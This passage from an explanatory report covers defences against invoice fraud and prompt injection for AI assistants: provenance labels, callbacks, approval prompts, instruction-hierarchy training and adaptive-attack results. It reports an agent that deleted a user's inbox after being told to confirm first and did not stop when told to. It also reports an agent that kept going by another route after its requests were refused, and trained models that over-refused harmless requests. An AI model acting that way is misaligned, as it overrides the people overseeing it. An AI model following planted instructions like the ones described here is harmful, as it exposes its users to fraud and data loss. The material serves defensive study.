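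An assistant that works for a firm all day reads mail, web pages and notes based on both. If each result takes the least trusted label among its sources, almost everything soon becomes untrusted, a problem security researchers call label creep. The software then has to refuse most actions or keep asking a person to approve them. Repeated requests invite the careless approvals that CaMeL's developers expected.

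Kolluri and colleagues, from the same group at Microsoft, addressed this with PRUDENTIA, which builds on FIDES. They tell the model about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. Before reading an untrusted variable, the model must give a reason and list the tools it plans to use afterwards.

PRUDENTIA can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of text, which changes its label to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the user would normally have to approve ten actions separately, but after endorsing the email she doesn't have to approve each one. However, an eleventh instruction hidden in the same email would become trusted too. If the clerk endorsed the message about the new bank account, she would be making the same decision as when she updates the account on file.

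The researchers counted how many approvals each design needed for the AgentDojo tasks it completed. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked before every action with consequences needed about 48. Adding labels and asking only when an action broke a policy reduced this to 32, and FIDES reduced it to 19. With o4-mini, FIDES needed 37 approvals and PRUDENTIA needed 19, with similar completion rates of 76% and 73%.

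These figures make the drawbacks of labels look smaller. With o3-mini and no approvals, PRUDENTIA completed 59% of the tasks, FIDES 50%, and the agent that had to ask about everything 24%. Labels let an assistant do more by itself if a company would otherwise make a person approve every payment and email, but less if the company would otherwise let it act without restrictions. Kolluri and colleagues also assumed that people would approve legitimate actions and stop malicious ones, which is optimistic for people who are tired of being asked.

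Another approach is to stop labels from spreading from text the model did not use. An assistant may read five emails and base its answer on two, but the usual rule gives the answer the labels of all five. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) try to detect which inputs mattered by measuring attention, the mechanism that carries information from one part of a text to another in a language model. A model also attends to text it doesn't use, so they trained their tool on labelled examples to tell the two apart.

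When set to miss about 1% of the inputs that affected an output, the tool correctly cleared between 44% and 66% of the inputs that had no effect, depending on the model. In a test with an AI agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels, and the integrity policy still stopped every attack.

This helps less than one might expect from the percentages. In the programs that Xu and colleagues examined, only 12% to 14% of inputs had no effect on the output, so even a perfect tool would leave most labels unchanged. The 1% is also an average for cases like those used to set up the tool, so it is a poor guide to how often an attacker could succeed by looking for unusual wording that influences the model while appearing unused.

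## Verification callbacks

Provenance labels can stop an AI assistant from paying the account given in the $4,800 message, but they don't show whether the supplier has changed banks, so somebody has to ask the supplier. In a verification callback, a person confirms a request with its supposed author using contact details known beforehand, not ones supplied in the request. The clerk would call the supplier at the telephone number in the firm's own records before anybody changed the account on file.

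The call works even if the clerk can't recognise a false email. It also works against a fraudster who has broken into the supplier's mailbox and whose messages pass every email check, unless he has also taken over the supplier's telephone.

### How a callback works

A firm can't telephone somebody about every payment, so it needs a rule for when to call. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) advises companies to use a second channel to verify requests for changes in account information. An earlier FBI notice, *Business Email Compromise Contributes To Large Scale Business Losses Nationwide*, extends verification to changes in invoices and contact information. Changes in contact information are easy to overlook, but if a clerk accepts a supplier's new telephone number without checking it, a later call to the number on file may reach the fraudster.

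The clerk has to get the phone number from a source the requester couldn't have influenced. JD Supra reports that the FBI advised companies in May 2017 to use previously known numbers. JPMorgan Chase's *Defending against business email compromise* tells clients never to use a number from an email and never to rely on an incoming call. A caller can falsify the number on the clerk's display, but if the clerk calls the number on file, she normally reaches its real owner.

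The clerk should ask about the change itself, not just whether the supplier sent an email that morning. AFP (2026), a survey of 465 people who manage companies' money, found that 39% of organisations still received genuine emails that fraudsters had intercepted. A supplier whose email was intercepted could truthfully say that it had sent one. Asking the supplier to state the new account number is also safer than reading it out, because a busy person may say yes without comparing the digits.

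If nobody answers, the payment should wait. In 2017 the FBI advised companies to hold requests for international transfers for an extra period so that they could verify them. According to JD Supra, these frauds often happen at the end of a business day or week, and the fraudsters press their victims to act quickly or secretly. A firm that paid whenever it couldn't reach the supplier would be most vulnerable at those times.

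Staff also have to make the call before they change the bank details. One company in the AFP survey said a scammer took over a key supplier's mailbox and sent new bank details, which staff entered into the system before the treasury department could confirm them. JPMorgan Chase therefore recommends separately checking that somebody has made the call. The dispute between Clorox and its help-desk contractor suggests why a firm might want more than an assurance that staff are carrying out checks.

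### When the attacker supplies the channel

Kevin Mitnick broke into companies' systems, often by deceiving their employees, before he became a security consultant. *The Art of Deception* (Mitnick, Simon and Wozniak, 2003) recommends training employees to take a caller's telephone number and call back when a stranger makes a sensitive request. This advice is incomplete, because an impostor can give a number he controls.

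*Social Engineering from Kevin Mitnick* (Warne, 2015) quotes Mitnick's account of calling a company's IT department under an employee's name. The man who answered followed a security rule by asking for a callback number, and Mitnick gave him an internal extension with a voicemail box that Mitnick had just had activated. The man also followed the company's rule against giving out passwords by telephone, but he agreed to leave the password with a secretary in a sealed envelope.

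Companies still make this mistake. Another firm in the AFP survey received new bank details from someone posing as a client, and its staff called the number in the email to confirm them. The firm kept its money only because its system failed to update the details correctly and a later transfer to the fraudster's account bounced.

The best-known recent case involved much better imitation. In mid-January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. According to the South China Morning Post, the message was about a secret transaction. The employee was suspicious at first, Fortune (2024) reports, but put his doubts aside after joining a video call with deepfakes (AI-generated imitations) of the chief financial officer and other colleagues.

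He made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week, totalling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million). Hong Kong Free Press (2024) quotes the police as saying they received a report on 29 January, after all the money had gone. According to Dezeen, he discovered the fraud by raising the matter with the group's headquarters.

The fraudsters were behind both the message and the video call, so the call added no independent evidence. It felt like confirmation because a face and a voice are much harder to fake than an email. The employee would probably have learned the truth before the first transfer if he had called the chief financial officer on a number from the company directory, but the supposed secrecy of the transaction gave him a reason not to ask around.

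Deepfakes are still fairly rare in payment fraud. In the AFP survey, 7% of the organisations that had experienced fraud reported a deepfake attempt. A callback to a known number protects against deepfakes just as it does against forged emails, because it relies on who owns the telephone line and not on whether the clerk recognises a voice.

### Evidence that callbacks prevent losses

JPMorgan Chase describes the callback as the only true way to protect against business email compromise. Little evidence supports a claim that strong, and most of it consists of opinions and individual cases.

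In AFP's survey, 94% of organisations verified transfer requests by calling an authorised contact on a number from official records. Of the professionals who rated this control, 63% considered it very effective, the highest share for any of the eight controls. Only 42% said the same of training employees to recognise fraudulent emails.

Treasury staff rated their own procedures in the survey, which doesn't compare losses at companies that call back with losses at companies that don't. That comparison would be difficult because only about 28 of the 465 organisations had no callback, and they probably differed from the others in many ways. Having a procedure also doesn't mean that employees follow it. In Hofling's hospital study, 21 of 22 nurses set out to follow a telephone order even though hospital rules prohibited such orders.

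Callbacks are nearly universal, but they can't reduce the number of attempts, so the fact that 74% of organisations encountered business email compromise in 2025 isn't evidence against them. AFP estimates that about 20 of every 100 attempts at payment fraud of any kind succeed. This is more troubling, but the published summary doesn't show in how many of the successful cases staff skipped the call or called the wrong number.

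Insurance claims provide evidence from actual losses. Insurance Journal (2024) describes an analysis by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter of more than 550 successful frauds, which concluded that multifactor authentication and awareness training may be the top two controls. Multifactor authentication makes a mailbox harder to take over by requiring something besides a password to log in. But claims data leave out the frauds that a callback stopped, so they are a poor measure of how well callbacks work.

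The best argument for callbacks is that a fraudster who can write any email he likes still has to control the supplier's known telephone line, deceive the person who answers it, or rely on the clerk not to call. This is a good reason to expect a correct callback to detect most frauds, but nobody has measured the proportion well.

### When a call is worth making

Let p be the chance that a request is fraudulent, d the chance that a callback detects the fraud if there is one, L the loss if the fraud succeeds, and c the cost of the call. The firm should call when

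p × d × L > c.

Suppose that one request in a thousand is fraudulent, a call detects 90% of frauds, a successful fraud costs $50,000, and a call costs $10, or a quarter of an hour of staff time at $40 an hour. The expected saving is

0.001 × 0.9 × $50,000 = $45,

so each call saves the firm $35 on average after its cost. These are illustrative numbers, not measurements. With the same d, L and c, calling is worthwhile as long as at least one request in 4,500 is fraudulent.

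For $4,800, the saving is only $4.32 if one message in a thousand is false, so under the formula a call doesn't seem worthwhile. But that rate is probably too low for messages announcing new bank details, because those are the messages a fraudster needs to send. If one in a hundred of them is false, the saving rises to $43.20, which is why the FBI's advice concentrates on changes.

The loss may also be larger than one invoice, because once the firm has changed the account on file, later payments go to the fraudster too until the supplier complains. If the supplier complains only after three invoices of $4,800, the saving is $12.96 even at one in a thousand. But L should include only money the firm can't get back. In the AFP survey, 30% of organisations that had experienced fraud recovered more than three quarters of what they lost, and 20% recovered nothing.

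Arup's transfers averaged about $1.7 million. At that size, a $10 call would be worthwhile if only one request in 150,000 were fraudulent.

### Confirmation prompts

An AI assistant can ask its user for approval before making a payment or taking another consequential action. This resembles a callback but differs in who answers and what the answer establishes.

| | Callback about the $4,800 | Confirmation prompt |
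|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | New bank or contact details | A tool call that pays, sends or deletes |
| Who answers | The supplier | The clerk |
| Route | The telephone number on file | A window that the application controls |
| What the answer establishes | Whether the account is the supplier's | Whether the clerk wants this payment |
| If nobody answers | The firm holds the payment | The software doesn't run the tool call |

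Asking the user to confirm an action is a good remedy for principal confusion. If an email tells an assistant to send customer data to a stranger, and the assistant checks with the clerk it works for, she knows she never asked for this and can refuse. But if an email gives a new bank account for a supplier, she knows no more than the assistant about whether the account is really the supplier's. OpenAI's current Model Spec recommends that the assistant ask her before paying the new account, but this helps only if it leads her to call the supplier.

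The application has to enforce the confirmation prompt. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recalls a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. Software that withholds the tool call until somebody approves it does not depend on how the model interprets an instruction like hers.

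Designers also have to choose how much each approval covers. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys the options. Some systems ask for approval once, for a whole plan. Others let an agent work inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and ask only when an action would reach outside it. Some let the user edit an action instead of accepting or refusing it as is, so the clerk could correct the account number and approve the payment.

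### Approval by habit

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, accept 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%.

Most of the commands are probably safe, so a careful user would approve most of them too. To find out how carefully people read the approval prompts, Anthropic had a research company run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, who didn't know which behaviour it was measuring. At some point in each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

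The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated reviewer. Even so, the 17% and 5% figures come from the same study, and one would expect such a fall if people stop reading prompts that are almost always harmless.

Many users avoid approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command without making its effect clear, with some reports falling into both groups.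 *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust in the agent.

In the formula, habit lowers d. The table keeps the earlier values for everything else.

| Chance of detecting the fraud (d) | Expected saving | After a $10 cost |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $45.00 | +$35.00 |
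| 50% | $25.00 | +$15.00 |
| 20% | $10.00 | $0 |
| 13.6%, the testers' average | $6.80 | –$3.20 |
| 5%, after 50 or more prompts | $2.50 | –$7.50 |

A $10 check is not worthwhile if it detects fewer than one fraud in five. The detection rates in the last two rows are for dangerous computer commands, so those rows only illustrate what might happen with payments.

Clicking a button costs far less than $10. In an experiment by Yan, people who had to approve each of an agent's 18 actions spent about 8 seconds on each, or 9 cents' worth of time at $40 an hour. At that cost, even a prompt that detects 5% of frauds is worth having if one request in a thousand is fraudulent. But 95% of the frauds still get through, leaving $47.50 of the original $50 expected loss. The formula shows whether a check saves more than it costs, and even a very weak check can do that if it is cheap enough.

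It also treats each check as independent, but unnecessary prompts make people less attentive to later ones. If 50 routine prompts reduce detection from 17% to 5%, the expected saving from a later prompt that matters falls by $6. A firm that wants its clerk to notice a changed bank account should therefore keep other prompts to a minimum.

Letting users set rules in advance doesn't necessarily solve this. In Yan's experiment, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent for a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. People who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions. Another group first set rules for four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting files, by choosing whether the agent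 should always do them, never do them or ask first. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that the agent asked about. This group blocked only about 40% of all the unrequested actions.

Some of those approvals were probably sincere. In the second group, everyone the agent asked about calling the airport to confirm a flight said yes, and a real traveller might want that call. No attacker was involved, so the results measure how often people let an agent exceed its task, not how often they miss fraud. Still, they suggest that a rule to "ask me" often postpones a decision that people then make quickly.

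Users examine some approval requests more closely than others. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. They may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to security, but the higher rate shows that they are reading the plans.

### Safe Url

OpenAI's Safe Url reduces the number of questions by asking only about the risk that a web address will leak private information. An address can contain data, so an attacker who gets an assistant to open an address on his site can receive that information. The user may not notice, since the assistant can make the request in the background when it loads an image.

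OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check that software runs before an assistant opens a web address automatically. The software looks for that exact address in OpenAI's index of public web addresses, built by a program that scans the web without access to users' conversations or accounts. An address in the index existed independently of the conversation, so it is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. If the address is not in the index, the software tells the assistant to try another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

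OpenAI considered a list of trusted websites but found two problems with it. Many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, which an attacker could exploit. A strict list would also produce frequent false alarms, which can train people to click through warnings.

The index is like the telephone number on file, because the party who wants the data sent did not supply it. OpenAI describes a warning that also shows the user the information the assistant is about to transmit, and she can usually tell whether she wants a stranger to have, for example, her address.

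Users still have to confirm some legitimate links. If a site's owner asks OpenAI not to catalogue its pages, OpenAI asks the user to confirm every link to that site. Safe Url also doesn't check whether a page's content is true, so it would not stop the assistant from reading false bank details on a public page.

### Approvals tied to one payment

A user may approve one action and the software may then carry out another, for instance because the agent changed the details in between. Banks had to deal with a similar problem when customers began paying online. A European rule called dynamic linking, in *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, ties each approval to a particular payment:

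- The payer must see the amount and the payee.
- The authentication code must be specific to that amount and payee.
- The bank must check that the code matches the original amount and the payee the payer agreed to.

A code for a $4,800 payment to the supplier therefore can't authorise a payment of $48,000, or one of $4,800 to somebody else. The European Banking Authority notes that the rule doesn't specify a technical method or require the payer's own device to compute the code.

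If an assistant were making the payment, the payment software would show the clerk the amount and account number, record the clerk's approval of exactly those values, and refuse the payment if either changed. This approval works much like the single-use capability for an approved invoice, except that the clerk grants it at the moment of payment.

The clerk could give her approval on a separate device. The European Banking Authority's *Usage of SMS for dynamic linking* discusses banks that send the payment details and the code to the payer's phone. A separate device helps if an intruder controls the computer running the assistant and can change what its screen displays. Agent software has started to offer something similar. According to *Auto Mode*, an unofficial guide to Claude Code, the program can forward permission prompts to a user's phone through a messaging service. But a phone adds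 little if it only repeats the assistant's description, so the payment system should send the details itself.

Paying everything due by Friday could require dozens of approvals. The European Banking Authority's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions* describes a provision for using one code to approve a batch of payments, with the code specific to the total amount and the payees. The clerk would make one decision instead of forty, but could easily miss one wrong account in the batch. The software could help by putting any payee whose details had changed at the top of the list.

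A clerk can still send money to a fraudster when her approval is bound to a specific payment. If she believes the message about the new account, she will approve that account number when it appears on her phone, and the bank will make exactly the payment she agreed to.

### A summary from the deceived assistant

An assistant that has accepted a false email as true will also tend to describe the payment falsely. It might ask the clerk to approve "$4,800 to our usual supplier at its updated account", and she would then be judging the payment by the fraudster's story.

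*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder version of the problem, in which everything in the agent's request for permission is true. A user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. A planted instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice records into a report, and the agent then asks permission to send the auditor that report. The recipient is right and the file name looks ordinary, so the user would have to know how the agent made the file to see the problem.

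The researchers built a monitor that records the agent's actions and which files it used to make others, ignoring the agent's own account. Before an action, the screen shows the user's original restriction and the combined effect of the steps so far, for example that the attachment came from full invoice records. It links this description to the recorded events so the user can check it.

Eighty volunteers tested four versions of the approval screen, 20 on each. Everyone made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's restrictions.

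| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

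Giving people more facts produced most of the improvement. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, but with so few participants, the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance.

The better screens also led people to refuse more legitimate requests, which the simple formula leaves out. If each wrong refusal costs $50, moving from the short description to the stated consequence would cost about $3 per request in extra refusals and 19 cents in extra time. With the earlier values for p and L, it would save $15.40 by catching more frauds. The real benefit may well be smaller, because half the requests in the study were malicious, and people who rarely see a bad request are less attentive, as Anthropic's testers were.

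The monitor can also be wrong. In a separate test without volunteers, it missed or could not judge 13 of 120 violations. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but mistaken summary could mislead people in the way the screen is meant to prevent, and they have not yet tested whether users would notice the mistake.

### When the principal is deceived or absent

A confirmation prompt protects a principal from an assistant's mistake, but it can't correct a false belief the principal already holds. The clerk may already believe the false message, perhaps because she read it before the assistant processed it or because the fraudster telephoned her. She will then approve the payment however clearly the screen describes it, like the Arup employee, who was authorised to make transfers and intended to make each one.

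The software could therefore refuse to change a supplier's bank details without evidence from outside the conversation between the clerk and the assistant, such as a logged call to the supplier that includes the number dialled. The choice of contact matters for assistants too. To check a report that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts, the laboratory agents Doug and Mira wrote to one of those accounts.

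An assistant might make the call itself, which could reduce the cost to a few cents and justify calls about much smaller payments. It would need the same precautions as a clerk. Ordinary software should take the phone number from the supplier file, because a deceived assistant might choose the one in the email. The supplier's reply is also text from a third party, so the assistant should be able to use it only to confirm or reject the account number.

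Many agents run when nobody is there to answer a prompt. The prompt may wait for hours, so the agent's designer has to decide what happens in the meantime. Payment departments sensibly treat silence as a refusal and hold the payment. Anthropic's Claude Code does something similar. If its automated reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, the program normally stops and asks a person, but when it runs without a user interface, it ends the process.

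An assistant with forty invoices to pay would usually do better to set aside a doubtful payment and carry on with the others than to stop everything. Holding too many actions also keeps harmless work from getting done. When Hossain and colleagues' monitor had only part of the record and blocked whatever it couldn't judge, agents completed just 76.7% of harmless tasks.

The hold must also cover every way of achieving the result. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several permission requests, saw the agent continue by another approach, and could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit. If the clerk's silence blocks a bank transfer to the new account, the software should also block a card payment to it and any change to the supplier file until she returns and calls the supplier.

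## Training, damage limits and divided duties

A callback protects the firm only if the clerk remembers to make it. Companies usually train their staff to do so, and AI developers train their models to resist deception too. Neither kind of training works every time, so a firm also needs limits on what one deceived clerk or assistant can do.

### Training employees

In the office-key experiment at Twente, employees who had been told about social engineering gave up their keys less often. *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, by Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, tested how long such an effect lasts. Some departments at the university received a leaflet about scams and a card holder with a printed reminder one or two weeks before the test. Students then telephoned 48 researchers, claimed that their computers were sending spam, and asked them to download and run a program.

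The campaign seems to have worked for only a week. Of the employees who had not had it, 46.15% complied (12 of 26). The figure was 9.1% (1 of 11) one week after the campaign and 54.6% (6 of 11) after two weeks.

With groups this small, one person changes the result by nine percentage points. Bullée and colleagues report both the drop and the rebound as statistically significant, but an exact test, which suits small groups better, puts the probability of each arising by chance at about 6%. They also counted anyone who couldn't remember the material as untrained. The two trained groups therefore contained only people who remembered the campaign, which makes it more striking that six of 11 complied after two weeks.

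Two much larger studies tested training against phishing, in which attackers send fake emails to trick people into clicking a link or entering a password. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, through eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing. Employees who clicked saw a training page, except for a randomly chosen control group, who saw an error message.

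Training hospital employees lowered their odds of clicking a phishing link by 9.5%, and the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email mattered far more. A message about an Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8%. By the end of the study, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. The hospital's compulsory annual course made no measurable difference, as employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who were overdue.

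One reason is that people hardly looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. Those who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who received one and didn't finish. The lesson itself may have helped. Those who finished may simply have been more careful, but Ho and colleagues found no such benefit among people who finished a static page.

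An earlier study, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022), found that training did harm. A company sent simulated phishing emails to more than 14,000 employees over 15 months. Half of them saw a voluntary training page if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password. That half went on to perform 2,730 dangerous actions, compared with 2,155 in the other half. In a later questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, which may partly explain the result.

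Warnings on the emails themselves worked much better. Employees who saw no warnings performed 2,994 dangerous actions, compared with 998 among those who saw a short warning and 893 among those who saw a detailed one. The real effect is probably smaller, because the company put these warnings only on its simulated emails and some employees may have learned to recognise the exercise. Still, employees see a warning when they are deciding what to do with an email, so they don't have to remember it for two weeks.

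The company also gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10% of the reports of simulated emails came within five minutes of delivery. Lain and colleagues estimate that if an attacker wrote to 100 people in a company of 1,000, the company would probably get its first report within five minutes. One alert person can therefore protect the others, even though staff are unreliable individually. The button does less for the clerk with the $4,800 message, who may be the only person to receive it.

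### Training models to rank instructions

Developers have tried to train models to recognize whose instructions take priority. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) started this line of work at OpenAI. It compared existing models to a computer that runs every program with full privileges, and proposed ranking the operator's instructions first, then the user's, then those in tool results, much like the Model Spec's chain of command.

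"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes how OpenAI researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of example. In the first, the instructions were compatible. The researchers split a request, such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish", into pieces, gave the pieces different ranks, and trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. In the second, a lower-ranking instruction conflicted with a higher one, and they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower one. To make examples for web browsing, they trained another model to insert instructions into search results, rewarding it when those instructions misled the first model.

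The trained model was 63% better at keeping the operator's instructions secret. It was also more than 30% better at resisting jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to get around safety training, although its training examples contained none. But it refused some harmless requests.

For simplicity, Wallace and colleagues assumed that the model should ignore every instruction in a web page or tool result, which would not suit an assistant that pays emailed invoices.

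OpenAI later made the ranking more precise. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, start with the set of all possible responses and go through the instructions from the highest rank to the lowest. If B is the set of responses still allowed, and C is the set that would satisfy the next instruction, the new allowed set is

B ∩ C, if at least one response is in both sets, and otherwise B.

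A model should therefore follow a lower-ranking instruction when it can do so without breaking a higher one, and ignore it when it can't. Suppose the firm has told its assistant to pay only the accounts on file. The message about the new account conflicts with that instruction, so the assistant ignores the message. But if the firm has said only that suppliers should be paid on time, paying the new account satisfies both instructions, so under this rule the assistant should pay it. A model that ranks instructions perfectly could still lose the $4,800, because ranking helps only when instructions conflict.

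To train GPT-5-Mini on this rule, Guo and colleagues used very simple tasks, such as never revealing a certain number, so that a failure would nearly always mean the model had obeyed the wrong instruction. During training, an attacking model wrote the lower-ranking messages and revised them after seeing how the current version of GPT-5-Mini responded. A short program graded the answers, which avoids rewarding a model for fooling a judge. The researchers also included harmless requests that looked forbidden. When they left these out, a helpfulness score fell from 0.773 to 0.613 because the model learned to refuse too often.

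Average robustness on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On OpenAI's fixed test of prompt injection, the score rose from 44% to 100%. The trained model did slightly worse in ordinary conversation.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the instruction hierarchy to five levels and compares it to Biba's "no write up" rule, which bans low-level programs from changing high-level files. The aims are similar, but an operating system enforces Biba's rule, whereas a model only tends to follow its training. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) points out that earlier work dealt only with text, although instructions can also arrive in images, such as scanned invoices, which are common.

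Training can also make a wrong label more dangerous. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that a model that has learned to trust privileged role tags will give more weight to whatever appears under one. If the clerk pastes the supplier's email into her own message, a better-trained assistant may be more likely to obey any instructions in the email.

### Recent scores

AI companies publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. On a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attacks' success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for the previous model. In September, Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on an external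 test of indirect injection.

OpenAI tests its models with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the results from August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, which come from the user, and on 3.77% of indirect attacks, which come in material from a tool. The indirect attacks succeeded about 75 times as often, and they are the kind that matters most to a firm whose assistant reads email.

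These results are much better than those for the 2025 ChatGPT email attack, which worked half the time, though the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. Real attackers also don't choose their attacks at random. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a similar point about its alignment tests: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

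### Attackers who go second

A fixed test uses attacks written before the defence existed, or at least without studying it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods that adapted to each one. Attack success against most of these defences had been reported as close to zero. Some attacks came from programs that kept revising their text based on the model's responses, and others came from an online competition with more than 500 participants.

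Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. One method, which trained a model to resist injections, let through 2% of attacks in a fixed test but 96% of adaptive attacks. Filters did little better. In a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

Fixed tests mislead because a model can learn what known attacks look like without learning to recognise attacks in general. Developers may also adjust a defence until it passes the test, even if they never train on it. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can't prove a defence robust, and that the best evidence available is that people tried very hard to break it and failed.

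However, the 90% figure does not estimate how often a firm's assistant would fail, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in some cases, detailed feedback from the defence. A fraudster with one chance to write to an accounts department has fewer advantages, unless he has practised on another copy of the assistant.

They also say that training works better when developers generate new attacks against the model as it learns, as Guo and colleagues did. Guo and colleagues then paid 127 people to attack the original and trained versions of GPT-5-Mini, with bounties for success. The testers broke the original in 36.2% of their assignments and the trained version in 11.7%. That is real progress, but still far from the perfect score on the fixed injection test, although the tasks were different. The trained model failed in only 0.4% of individual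 attempts, but testers made an average of 52 attempts per assignment.

### What models learn better than staff

Employees forget their training and often skip it, but a model does neither. Its developer can train it on thousands of attacks, and what it learns stays in its parameters until somebody changes them. The two-week decline at Twente has no obvious counterpart in an unchanged model.

OpenAI's essay on social engineering predicts that a maximally intelligent model will resist deception better than a human agent, but adds that using one may not always be feasible or affordable. The prediction seems plausible for routine phishing, because a model doesn't get tired and its developer can train it not to give in to an impatient caller.

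New attacks are harder for both people and models to resist, and in both cases the choice of attack made more difference than training did. In San Diego, using a different phishing email shifted the click rate by up to 29 percentage points, while training shifted it by 1.7 points. Against models, changing the attack raised the success rate from 2% to 96%.

General training can teach an assistant to stop and check a supplier's bank details, which is very useful, but it can't teach the assistant what the correct details are. The assistant has to get those from another source.

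### Refund caps and automatic flags

OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer service employee whose payment system caps refunds and whose other software flags possible phishing emails. These controls are deterministic, meaning they apply fixed rules to what the employee or agent tries to do, even when either has been deceived.

Suppose a shop lets its AI agent refund up to $50 per customer each month. If the payment software enforces that cap and the agent can't change it, a customer who lies to the agent can get at most $50 a month, however convincing the lie.

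A cap per customer is not enough if the trick spreads. An unusually generous employee can talk to only so many people in a day, but copies of an AI agent can serve thousands at once. If n customers use the same lie, the shop could lose n × $50, which is $500,000 for 10,000 customers. With a second cap D on all refunds in a day, the daily loss is at most the smaller of the two amounts:

min(n × $50, D).

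With D set at $2,000, the shop loses no more than $2,000 before the software stops paying. That also stops refunds to honest customers, so someone has to investigate quickly. An automatic flag can alert a manager when refunds reach, for example, twice their usual level. The alert should go directly to the manager, because an agent that believes the customers' stories would probably explain it away.

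The firm with the invoices would do better to limit payments to accounts that have recently changed, because a cap of $5,000 per payment would let the $4,800 through and a much lower one would block ordinary bills. The software could hold the first payment to a new account for three days and send a notice to the supplier's old contact address. A fraudster who has broken into the supplier's mailbox may delete the notice, so this doesn't replace the telephone call, but it gives the firm another chance to catch the fraud.

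Caps should cover totals as well as single payments. A weekly ceiling of $2 million on payments to unfamiliar accounts would probably have stopped the Arup fraud after one or two of the 15 transfers.

Money is unusually easy to cap. A limit on recipients would have kept Ash from sending a false accusation to its whole contact list, and a delay before permanent deletion would protect files. But one short message can give away a secret, and nobody can take it back, so to protect secrets a firm has to look at what the assistant can read and where it can send information.

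### Rules about combinations

OpenAI uses source-sink analysis, an older method from software security. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, such as an email, and a sink is an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances, such as sending data to an outsider. An attacker needs both, so designers can look for paths from a source to a sink and either block them or add a check.

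Taking away any one part of Willison's lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted text and external communication also prevents data theft. The danger comes from the combination, so a company that reviews permissions one by one could easily approve all three.

Meta broadened the idea in *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

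- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

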